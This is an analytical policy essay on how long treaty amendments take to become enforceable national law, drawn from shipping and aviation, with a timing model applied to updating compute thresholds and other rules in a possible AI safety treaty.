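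The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships)* (2021) has evidence for both sides, but about different ships. The paragraph that the committee cited is about foreign ships. Even before Britain implemented a MARPOL rule, British inspectors could act against a foreign ship that broke it, but only while the ship was in port or at anchor. They could record the fault, detain the ship temporarily or order it to unload illegal fuel, and the authorities could then refuse it access to ports. They could not seek a fine through the courts. These limits weaken enforcement, but they don't contradict the claim that most operators comply.

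The department expected the regulations to add no cost for British-owned ships that trade abroad. Complying with the new international requirements would cost British owners about £118 million a year, but they would have to pay the share for ships on foreign routes anyway to avoid detention, fines or bans in other countries. Lord Greenway, a crossbench peer who regretted the delay, agreed that most British ships had already adapted. He credited the stricter sulphur limits in special zones, including the North Sea and the English Channel.

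The memorandum's strongest evidence against the department concerns ships that sail only between British ports. The department admitted that it could not effectively enforce the requirements on these ships without the regulations. It estimated that the regulations would cost the ships' owners about £2 million a year, which implies that some of the ships did not already comply. Much of that cost probably came from the engine standards, because British law already banned the use of fuel above the 0.5% limit in British waters.

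If the £2 million is part of the £118 million, domestic ships accounted for less than 2% of the cost of compliance. But Vere told the Lords that in 2016 domestic shipping produced 11% of Britain's domestic nitrogen oxide emissions and 7% of its domestic sulphur dioxide emissions. The regulations would have cut only part of these emissions, since the strictest engine standard applied only to new ships. When Lord Tunnicliffe asked how many ships in British waters failed to meet the new standards, Vere did not have a figure.

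### General powers over unsafe ships

The department had another defence. Robert Courts, the shipping minister, told the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee in October 2021 that a missing regulation did not leave inspectors powerless, because the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 gave them general powers:

- Section 95 allows them to detain a dangerously unsafe ship.
- Section 49 allows them to detain a ship with too few crew.
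- Section 100 makes it an offence for an owner not to take all reasonable steps to operate a ship safely.
- Section 284 makes it an offence to disobey a detention notice.

Vere added section 98 in the 2023 debate on fire protection rules, which allows prosecution when a ship is dangerously unsafe.

These powers are a reasonable substitute for a missing rule when breaking that rule would put a ship in obvious danger. A passenger ship with no working fire detectors could be dangerously unsafe whether or not British law contains the latest version of SOLAS. A court might also treat the international standard as evidence of what a reasonable owner would do.

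They are much less useful for enforcing a precise technical standard. A ship that burns fuel with 0.6% sulphur breaks MARPOL, but the sulphur doesn't put the ship at risk. A master who fails to report lost containers also breaks a rule without putting the ship at risk, although the containers may endanger others. Even when safety is at stake, a prosecutor who relies on the general offences must prove that the ship was dangerous or the owner unreasonable. Under a specific regulation, the prosecutor usually only has to show that the ship didn't meet the standard. According to Hansard, Vere accepted that the fire regulations were still necessary because they gave the industry clarity about particular offences and penalties.

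The department had written in a letter that inspections in foreign ports kept standards consistent even when some nations' laws were out of date. The Earl of Lindsay later asked Courts whether it had chosen to rely on other countries instead of legislating on time. Courts denied that relying on others would ever be a policy decision. Even so, British-flagged ships abroad depended on foreign inspectors to enforce amendments that were missing from British law.

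### Did the missing rules make ships less safe?

Detention figures give the department some support. In July 2020, Britain topped the Paris MoU's White List, which ranks flags with good records (UK Ship Register, 2020), while many overdue rules were still missing from British law. The ranking covers three years of inspections. Britain later fell to 13th, according to TradeWinds, and then to 24th in the Paris MoU's latest figures.

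| Assessment | Inspections of UK ships | Detentions | Detention rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When ranked first | 1,072 | 10 | 0.9% | 1st |
| 2018–2020 | 922 | 17 | 1.8% | 13th |
| 2023–2025 | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | 24th |

The detention rate roughly tripled while the department cleared most of its backlog. If missing rules had been a major cause of detentions, the rate should have fallen. Clearing the backlog is very unlikely to have made ships worse. The rate for all flags also rose, from about 3% in 2019 to more than 4% in 2025, and a few detentions can move a small fleet several places in the rankings. A flag's record therefore seems to depend mostly on other factors, such as maintenance and the quality of its operators.

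These figures are a crude test of compliance with the missing amendments, because they count serious faults of every kind. A narrower test is possible for the fire protection rules. In May 2023 Vere told the Lords that authorities had detained 21 British ships for fire-related failings since 2015, and that none of the detentions involved a breach of the SOLAS fire chapter. She said she had seen no evidence that the delay had increased the risk of fire.

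Her figures are reassuring but incomplete. Inspectors detain a ship only for serious faults, so a vessel could fail to meet a newer requirement for years without appearing in the count. Vere did not say which rules the 21 ships had broken. Officials had reported that the British ships they surveyed were "mostly in compliance" with the updated chapter, but when peers asked how many were not, Vere gave no number. Baroness Randerson pointed out that some of the missing rules concerned construction materials, and that nobody in the debate had evidence of whether there was a problem.

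There seems to be no documented accident or failed prosecution that clearly resulted from an IMO amendment missing from British law. This is only weak evidence that the delays were harmless, because prosecutors rarely take pollution cases to court even when they have a specific offence to use, and an accident investigator may have no reason to ask when a rule entered national law.

The closest case is a British rule that did not come from a treaty. After an accident, investigators recommended in 2009 that certain cargo ships carry alarms to warn of water collecting in the bottom of the hull. Ministers made the rule 12 years later. According to the Hansard debate *Merchant Shipping (Cargo Ship) (Bilge Alarm) Regulations 2021* (2021), it applied to 425 British ships, an alarm cost about £100 and there had been nine similar incidents since 1996. The department had considered the number of ships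 too small to justify separate regulations. Some of the incidents happened before the recommendation, so it is unclear how many the rule could have prevented. But not all owners fitted the alarms voluntarily, even though they were cheap, and foreign inspectors had no treaty standard to enforce.

In a comparable aviation case, Britain was late in issuing its order on reporting obstacles to aircraft. In the year to July 2019, before reporting became compulsory, owners and developers sent the Civil Aviation Authority about 4,000 notifications. This suggests that many complied voluntarily, but nobody knew how many obstacles went unreported. Courts did not say that the voluntary system was good enough.

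### When practice can run ahead of law

Companies are most likely to follow an international rule before their own country adopts it when foreign authorities inspect them often, a failed inspection can shut them out of a valuable market, and an outsider can tell whether they have complied. A tanker that regularly visits several countries meets the first two conditions for most equipment rules. A domestic ferry meets neither, so the delay in national law is a fair measure of how long authorities cannot effectively enforce the rule on it.

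Governments can sometimes write a rule so that it meets the third condition. Inspectors cannot easily find out what fuel a ship burned mid-ocean, but they can test the fuel in its tanks when it is in port. In October 2018, IMO therefore agreed to ban most ships from even carrying fuel above the new sulphur limit. The duty to report lost containers is harder to check. An inspector might notice that containers are missing, but would need other records to show when the master found out and whom the master told.

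Relying on foreign inspectors also requires other governments to be ready to act. One late country can benefit from inspections elsewhere, but if every country waited for the others, fewer authorities would have the staff, guidance and penalties to enforce a new rule. Some enforcement would remain, because the British case shows that inspectors can detain a foreign ship over a treaty rule missing from their own law. Enforcement would be weakest where it relies on fines, and against ships that never enter port and companies that operate only at home.

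## How do the international and domestic delays combine?

The international and domestic delays overlap because a government can start work on its own rule before the amendment binds it, so adding the two together would overstate the total. The small model below illustrates how they combine. Some of its inputs come from treaties and official records, and the others are assumptions.

### The formula

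The model counts months from the day an amendment is adopted and has three inputs:

- *e* is the lead time, from adoption to the date the amendment binds or applies internationally.
- *s* is the time from adoption until a government starts its domestic work.
- *w* is the length of that work, from the first policy analysis to a finished national rule.

National law is ready after s + w months. The rule becomes enforceable on that date or on the international date, whichever is later:

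time to an enforceable rule = max(e, s + w)

The domestic lag is any excess of s + w over e:

domestic lag = max(0, s + w − e)

The model assumes that no government enforces an amendment before its international date, although a few, such as Malta, have the power to.

The examples use 24 months for w, which is the estimate Robert Courts gave the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee for a British regulation. The lead times are 30 months, the default under SOLAS, and 8 months, which is usual at ICAO. The start dates are assumptions, with one government starting at adoption and the other waiting until the amendment binds it.

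| Lead time | Domestic work starts | National law ready | Rule enforceable | Domestic lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months (SOLAS default) | At adoption | 24 months | 30 months | None |
| 30 months (SOLAS default) | At entry into force | 54 months | 54 months | 24 months |
| 8 months (ICAO) | At adoption | 24 months | 24 months | 16 months |
| 8 months (ICAO) | At applicability | 32 months | 32 months | 24 months |

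If a government starts its domestic work at adoption, cutting the lead time from 30 months to 8 saves only 6 months, because the domestic work takes 24 months and determines the date once the lead time is shorter than that. A government that waits for the binding date before starting would save the full 22 months, but its national law would still take effect two years after that date.

A rule with a shorter domestic lag can still take longer to become enforceable. If the government starts immediately, it has no lag under SOLAS and 16 months of lag under ICAO, yet the ICAO rule is enforceable six months sooner. The lag measures how late a state is, so a treaty can reduce it just by setting a later date.

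The benefit of a shorter lead time depends on how fast governments can legislate. The next table assumes that domestic work starts immediately and varies only its length.

| Domestic work | Enforceable with a 30-month lead time | Enforceable with an 8-month lead time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dynamic reference) | 30 months | 8 months | 22 months |
| 12 months | 30 months | 12 months | 18 months |
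| 24 months | 30 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 36 months | None |

### Actual lead times

SOLAS amendments usually enter into force sooner than the 30-month default. Most of those adopted between late 2008 and May 2012 took 19 or 20 months, according to the Hong Kong Marine Department's list of adoption and entry-into-force dates. The department's older list, *SOLAS 1974 and its Amendments*, shows similar times for 1999 to 2002, although one amendment from May 1998 took about 50 months.

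If the lead time is 19 months and a government needs 24 months to do the work, it will finish five months late even if it starts at adoption. Shortening the lead time further would not make its rule enforceable any sooner, so the six-month saving in the main example is too high for most of the amendments on these lists.

Under the four-year cycle that IMO revived, the treaty timetable can instead cause nearly all the delay. An ordinary amendment adopted in December 2026 would miss the January 2028 date for entry into force and wait until January 2032, about 61 months after adoption. A government could do nothing for three years and still change its law in time. A lead time of 24 months would save about three years.

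ICAO's lead times vary too. On 27 March 2026 it limited airline passengers to two power banks each and banned recharging them in flight. Both rules took effect the same day, according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*, so e was zero. A country that needed two years to change its regulations would therefore have a domestic lag of the full two years, while a country with a suitable dynamic reference could have no lag.

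On the same day, ICAO's Council changed the standards on accident investigation to deal with conflicts of interest. The changes apply from 23 November 2028, almost 32 months later, which ICAO says gives states time to transpose them into national law. A government that needs 24 months can wait nearly eight months before starting and still meet that date. If a government finishes early, the changes still take effect on that date unless it chooses to apply them sooner.

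### Starting before adoption

With ICAO's usual lead time, a government that needs 24 months can avoid a domestic lag only by starting 16 months before adoption (s = −16 in the model). This is possible in principle because ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted standard, so the government would start about eight months after the proposal.

If the government started work before adoption, the rule would become enforceable about 32 months after the proposal. If it waited for adoption, the rule would take 48 months. The Environmental Protection Agency started early on the American exemptions for methyl bromide.

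If the international text changes, officials may have to redo some of the work. They can reduce this risk by starting with tasks that depend less on the final wording, such as counting the companies affected or checking whether a minister already has the necessary powers. Governments with few specialists may still prefer to wait, because a proposal can fail.

### Time for inspectors and industry

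A rule can be enforceable before anyone is ready to apply it. Let *r* be the months that inspectors and companies need to prepare. If they can't start until the national rule is final, the rule works in practice after:

max(e, s + w + r)

If we assume r is 12 months, then with an immediate start and 24 months of domestic work, everyone is ready after 36 months, whether the lead time is 30 months or 8. The shorter treaty timetable therefore saves no time.

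The aviation associations ICCAIA, CANSO, IATA, IFALPA and IFATCA pointed out that new aircraft equipment follows this sequence. The United States, in its paper on ICAO's standards, said that some applicability dates were unachievable from the outset. In the model, that means w + r is longer than e, so even a government that starts at adoption will miss the date.

Other preparation can begin earlier. Inspectors can train on the adopted international text while lawyers draft the national rule, and shipping companies can write new crew instructions. If all the preparation starts at adoption, the total is the longest of e, s + w and r. In the example, the total falls from 36 months to 30 under SOLAS and to 24 under ICAO.

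This assumes that authorities have a training system to use. According to ICAO, only about 40% of states have a properly working training programme for airworthiness inspectors. Many of the others would probably need a longer r, but ICAO's audits don't show how much longer.

### An American test case

American rules on dangerous goods provide dates for several of these steps. ICAO publishes technical instructions for carrying such goods by air in two-year editions, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes each new edition into American regulations. PHMSA proposed a rule adopting the 2023–2024 edition in May 2023 and issued the final version the following year (PHMSA, 2024).

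PHMSA allowed companies to comply voluntarily from 1 January 2023. The rule took effect on 10 May 2024, and compliance became compulsory on 10 April 2025. The domestic lag was therefore about 16 months to the rule's effective date, or about 27 months to compulsory compliance. The 11 months between those dates are a real example of r. The two years in the edition's title had ended by the time it became compulsory.

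The next edition also arrived before the American rule was ready. The Compliance Center's *HM-215R* (2026) reports that the proposal to adopt the 2025–2026 edition came on 10 February 2026, more than 13 months into the period that edition covers. Federal agencies had already promised in December 2024 not to act against companies that followed the newer standards, according to PolicyRisk's *DOT Aims to Sync U.S. Hazardous Materials Rules with Global Standards*.

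A promise of this kind helps companies that trade abroad, because they don't have to choose between two sets of rules. But it does not let an inspector penalise a company that still follows the old rules, so the domestic lag continues.

We can't test the whole model with these dates because they don't show when PHMSA began its work, so we can't tell a late start from slow work. The same is true of the British rule on lost containers. If it takes effect in January 2027, about 31 months after adoption, the department may have started seven months late and needed 24 months, or started a year late and needed 19.

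Britain's late rules on seafarers' internet access and diet allow a rougher comparison with the model's late-start case, because public consultation began shortly before the amendments entered into force. The total delay was about 45 months from adoption, compared with 54 months in the model for the same 30-month lead time. The actual delay was probably shorter than the model's because officials had done some of the policy work before the consultation.

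### Many states

Suppose that each state has a two-in-three chance of being ready on time and that the states' chances are independent. The probability that all of them are ready falls quickly as the group grows:

| Number of states | Calculation | Chance that all are on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2/3)² | 44% |
| 5 | (2/3)⁵ | 13% |
| 10 | (2/3)¹⁰ | 2% |

The two-in-three figure is an assumption based on ICAO's finding that a third of its members struggle to set up full procedures for amending their aviation rules in time. That finding is about procedures, and whether a state finishes a change on time may also depend on how hard the change is.

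The calculation also assumes that states' delays are independent, but states may all be late for the same reason, such as a pandemic or an unclear international text. In the extreme case, where they are all on time or all late together, the chance that every state is on time stays at 67% however many there are. The real figure is probably between 67% and the figure under independence. If delays are independent, each of ten states would need about a 99% chance of being on time for the group to have a 90% chance of all being on time.

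The time until the last state is ready also grows with the size of the group. Suppose each state's domestic work takes 12, 24 or 36 months, with equal probability. Each state takes 24 months on average, but among ten states there is a 98% chance that at least one needs 36. Negotiators of a treaty that needs all ten should therefore plan for about three years.

Not every rule needs all ten states. The slowest state matters most when companies can easily move there to avoid the rule, or when a failure there can harm everyone else. For example, shipowners can change a ship's flag, although inspections in foreign ports make this less useful.

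Covering most of the activity is enough when harm falls roughly in proportion to the share covered. If the states responsible for 90% of ship traffic enforce a pollution limit, they can prevent most of the pollution even if the others are years late. SOLAS already takes activity into account, because objections count by tonnage as well as by number of states, as in the amendments on life-saving equipment published by the UK government (2020).

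With ten equally important states, the chance that at least eight are on time is about 30%, compared with 2% for all ten. If two of the ten account for 80% of the activity, covering that 80% on time depends only on those two, and the chance that both are on time is 44%. A treaty organisation with a small budget for legal help might do best to spend it on those two states, unless the activity could move elsewhere.

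### Queues

The model has so far treated each amendment separately. A ministry with several amendments may have to finish some before it can start others, so s will depend on how many are waiting.

Suppose six amendments a year need national rules and the ministry can start work on only four. After five years, 30 amendments have arrived and the ministry has started 20, so ten are waiting. If it takes them in order, a new amendment waits 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 years before work on it starts.

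If the work takes another 24 months, the national rule is ready 54 months after adoption, as late as if the ministry had ignored the amendment until it entered into force under SOLAS. The rule would be ready at the same time if the lead time were 8 months instead of 30. The wait also grows by six months every year, because two more amendments join the queue than leave it.

Courts told the Lords committee that his department could work twice as fast with twice as many people. If the ministry in the example doubled its capacity to eight amendments a year, it would clear the backlog of ten in five years. Raising capacity to six a year would only stop the backlog from growing, and each new amendment would still wait 20 months.

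Real workloads are harder to count because amendments vary so much in size. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) lists 13 amendments for that year. The three on aircraft operations only update references to another document, while one on aerodromes covers runway signs, lighting, ground handling and the height of obstacles near airports. A country's capacity to implement amendments is also uncertain. Britain completed 45 packages of maritime legislation between 2017 and November 2021, roughly nine or ten a year, but some contained many amendments.

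The four-year SOLAS cycle can create a queue even when a ministry has enough staff on average. If IMO adopts six amendments a year for four years, all 24 might enter into force on the same day. A ministry that can start work on six amendments a year will keep up if it starts each one at adoption. If it waits until they enter into force, it will start the last one almost four years after that date.

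Ministries can shorten a queue by putting several amendments into one regulation, as Britain did with 20 IMO resolutions on fire protection. This saves work, but the oldest amendment has to wait for the newest. Dynamic reference avoids that wait. If it covered two of the six amendments each year in the first example, the ministry could start work on the other four as they arrived, and no queue would form.

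## How fast could a treaty update AI safety rules in practice?

On ICAO's usual timetable, a treaty could change an AI safety rule in about eight months if amendments automatically became part of national law. On the SOLAS default timetable, the same change would take four and a half years if governments waited until the amendment bound them before changing national law. Neither timetable applies to AI yet. Under the main AI treaty that governments have signed, an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, and clauses that would allow faster changes exist only in researchers' drafts.

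### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Commission (2025) names eleven signatories from that day, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Article 28 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) lets any party propose an amendment. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, on which its member governments sit, may then approve it. The amendment enters into force on the thirtieth day after all parties have said they accept it. Unlike under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing blocks the amendment for everyone.

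If eleven parties took as long to accept as the ten states in the earlier example took to legislate, at least one would almost certainly need 36 months, so the amendment would probably bind nobody for three years. The domestic lag could still be short, since a government can change its own law before it accepts, but most of the delay would then come before the binding date.

The convention contains little that would need frequent amendment, because it has no technical annex or numerical limits and leaves most of the detail to national law. Each party must adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" and set up its own body to oversee compliance. Each also declares how it will deal with private companies, and can change that declaration at any time. A government could therefore tighten its rules on AI developers without amending the treaty, but the other parties would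 not have to do the same.

The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exclusion covers much of the work of training a new model. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could add a protocol with a technical annex and a faster amendment procedure.

### Drafts with faster clauses

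The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

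An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could amend the treaty by consensus, with immediate effect. Other parties could recommend changes but could not object to them. The head of a technical body could also change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Under the draft, updates would take far longer at the national level. Each party would have to ban training above the limits in its territory. To enforce separate restrictions on AI research, each party would also need an agency that can impose penalties, and would have to pass or amend laws where necessary. A thirty-day emergency limit would expire before most parliaments had debated a bill.

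The draft partly avoids this problem because it doesn't rely only on national penalties. American and Chinese inspectors would be present wherever developers trained models above the lower limit, and training could not start without written approval from both. If the limit were lowered, the inspectors could refuse approval the next day, regardless of national law. Few governments would accept foreign inspectors with that much power, and the draft acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

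An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a form of tacit acceptance for technical changes. If its executive council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the organisation announces the approval, so the whole process takes about nine months. A single objection sends the proposal to a conference of all parties. Scher and colleagues suggest an AI treaty could borrow the convention's distinction between technical changes and full amendments.

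### A threshold that went out of date

A treaty could require developers to test certain AI models for dangerous abilities and report the results to a national regulator. Its annex would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which also counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

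That threshold already misses some important models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). More efficient training can make a model more capable with the same computation or less.

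SB 53 applies to any company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold, but the company must publish reports only on new models that exceed it. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish also said relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

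California has partly planned for this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them.

### The same amendment on four timetables

Suppose that in January 2027 governments adopt an amendment lowering the annex's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. The four totals calculated earlier for shipping and aviation give very different dates for when a regulator could enforce the new threshold.

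Estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, allow these delays to be compared with the pace of AI. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

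| Timetable | Months from adoption | Enforceable | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Operations needed to match a 10²⁶ model of January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO lead time, dynamic reference | 8 | September 2027 | About 2 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| ICAO lead time, two years of domestic work from adoption | 24 | January 2029 | About 7 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| SOLAS default, domestic work from adoption | 30 | July 2029 | About 8 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
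| SOLAS default, domestic work from entry into force | 54 | July 2031 | 15 | 7.1 × 10²³ |

The doublings measure the length of the delay and are not a forecast. The trend could slow down or speed up, and a model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as dangerous. The recent past is a safer guide. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. An amendment adopted in March 2025 on a 24-month timetable would still not have been enforceable by then.

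The last column is based on the assumption that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If so, after about 25 months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. On the two slower timetables, the new threshold would already be too high to catch such a model when the threshold became enforceable. If the computation needed fell by five-sixths each year, the new threshold would be too high after about 15 months, and only the eight-month timetable would be fast enough.

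A treaty that copied the four-year SOLAS cycle would take longer than any row in the table, because the amendment would not even bind states until January 2032.

### How quickly AI laws take effect at home

Several AI laws have taken effect soon after passing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

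| Law | Signed, or in force | Applies from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | About 3 months |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | About 12 months |
| SB 315, Illinois: main duties | July 2026 | January 2027 | About 5 months |
| SB 315, Illinois: audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 6 months |
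| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 12 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, original date | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 24 months |

These gaps leave out the time it took to write and pass the laws. California's legislature received SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced AI, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. This is close to the two years that Robert Courts estimated for a British shipping regulation, although a new law on a disputed subject is harder to pass than a change to one number. The EU's AI Act took longer, entering into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

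The EU has also struggled to meet its own deadlines for AI rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until as late as December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. Companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would show them how to comply. Airlines and manufacturers had the same complaint about ICAO's deadlines, and an AI treaty that required new kinds of testing would probably draw it too.

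Changing a threshold takes much less preparation, at least for companies the law already covers. They already have a compliance team and a safety framework, and would use them for more models. A company that had never trained a model above the old threshold might need several months to hire people and set up tests.

States passed the three American laws, while a treaty would bind the federal government. The states' speed shows that legislators can act quickly on AI when they agree, but it is weak evidence of how long Congress would take.

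### Would a few states be enough?

An AI treaty might depend on far fewer countries than a shipping treaty. Scher and colleagues say most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China. If these two countries changed their laws on time, the new threshold would cover most frontier AI companies, even if many other governments were late.

Even a treaty that depends on only two states can be delayed. If each state has the two-in-three chance of being ready on time assumed earlier, both will be ready only 44% of the time, rising to 81% if each has a 90% chance. Substantial effort should therefore go into preparing both countries' laws in advance.

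A legislature can prepare by letting a regulator change technical thresholds, as the EU has done. The AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 lets the Commission change that number without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. This is a domestic version of tacit acceptance. If the United States and China gave their own regulators a similar power, the domestic work on a new threshold might take well under a year.

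The number of countries relevant to a treaty may also grow. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computation. If developers can build frontier models with fewer operations, smaller clusters of chips in more places start to matter. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

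Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations covers more models but requires more governments to enforce it. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for measuring computing capacity, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed, a developer needs about 23,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ in the same time takes about 2,300, which far more companies and countries can assemble.

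### The advantage of being late

A government that is late with a shipping rule gains little, because inspectors in foreign ports can still detain its ships. With AI, being late could be an advantage. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A domestic lag of 24 months is four times as long, so if one country enforced a strict new limit that much earlier than the other, its developers could lose their lead while both governments formally supported the same rule.

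Such a delay could happen without officials planning it. A ministry short of lawyers must choose which rules to write first, and it has little reason to hurry with one that holds back its own country's companies. Britain put off its maritime rules for a similar reason, because work with EU deadlines came first. A foreign competitor could not easily tell whether a delay was deliberate or caused by a staff shortage.

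Treaty drafters could reduce the advantage of waiting for others to act by applying a new limit only when every state on a short list has confirmed that its law is ready. No country would then have to go first. But the slowest state would set the date, and a government that wanted more time could withhold its confirmation. A final date for applying the limit, whether or not every state was ready, would prevent an indefinite wait, but states that were ready by then might have to apply the limit before the others did.

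Allowing states to depart from a rule if they notify the others works tolerably well in aviation, but it would be riskier for AI. Under a rule like Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state could announce that it would keep the old threshold and still remain in the treaty. The announcement would warn other states, but it could also give them a reason to keep the old threshold too. An AI treaty could allow differences in how governments supervise their developers but not in the threshold.

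### Inspecting a model

Nobody can tell from a finished AI model how many operations went into making it, whereas a port inspector can count a ship's lifeboats or test its fuel. Developers have those records, but according to IT之家, the large laboratories usually keep them secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary and covered most of its 2026 models as a group.

Even invited outsiders have trouble reporting what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and METR had unusually good access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to protect information that could help other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A foreign government would have to trust the conclusions without seeing much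 of the evidence for them.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" today. It plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, who would have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, verify safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators might do for AI roughly what classification societies do for ships, and would face the same doubts about inspectors who depend on the cooperation of the companies they inspect.

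Countries could still use market access as pressure by refusing to let a foreign company sell a model without proof that the model had passed the treaty's tests. This would be the nearest equivalent of port state control, and it might persuade developers to comply before their own governments had changed the law. But only the home government could enforce the rule on a model that a company used solely in its own laboratories, for example to do AI research.

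Chips may be easier to inspect than models, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But this monitoring would require new inspectors and equipment in every country with a data centre, so the preparation could take longer than the legal work.

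### Dynamic reference and a fixed schedule

A threshold suits a dynamic reference better than most treaty rules do, because an amendment changes only which models count. National law can contain the duty to test a covered model, the penalty and the regulator's powers from the start, so the usual gaps, such as a missing offence, would not delay the amendment. The clause should refer to the annex's whole definition of a covered model, not just the number, because governments may later want to replace training computation with another measure.

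American courts might still object to letting a foreign body decide who must obey the law. Congress could limit the problem by setting a range, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, and letting the treaty body set the threshold within it. Newly covered companies would also need clear notice. Shipowners expect IMO rules to change, but a small AI developer that had always been below the threshold might not know the annex existed.

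The treaty could avoid many amendments by including a schedule of future changes. The threshold in the annex might start at 10²⁶ and fall to a third of its previous level each January. Each country would write the schedule into its law once, so the later steps would take effect without domestic delay. The Montreal Protocol used fixed dates this way to phase out methyl bromide. Governments know much less about the future of AI than they did about pesticides, so the threshold might fall too fast and cover harmless models, or too slowly and miss dangerous ones. They could correct the schedule by tacit acceptance, and it would continue to apply while they negotiated.

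### Broad duties

Legislators can also leave the number out and write a duty that goes out of date more slowly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Because the law does not prescribe particular tests, a company can adopt a better test the same week it appears, without any change in the law.

An AI treaty could require each state to impose such a duty and let national regulators decide what satisfies it. The regulators could then respond to new evidence in weeks or months. This approach works best if they have enough expert staff. Aviation authorities often do not, even though they have had decades to build up their staff.

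Leaving requirements to each national authority, as SOLAS does in places, weakens a treaty's purpose of holding everyone to the same rule. If one AI regulator demanded three months of testing and another accepted a two-page statement, developers would have a good reason to move. The AI Act combines a numerical threshold with discretion. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations fall under the stricter rules by default, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose abilities justify it.

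### Emergency powers

The thirty-day power in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is the fastest of these mechanisms. Thirty days is about a quarter of METR's doubling time. But the power only helps if somebody can enforce the temporary limit while it lasts, which requires either the draft's resident inspectors or national laws that already recognise such limits.

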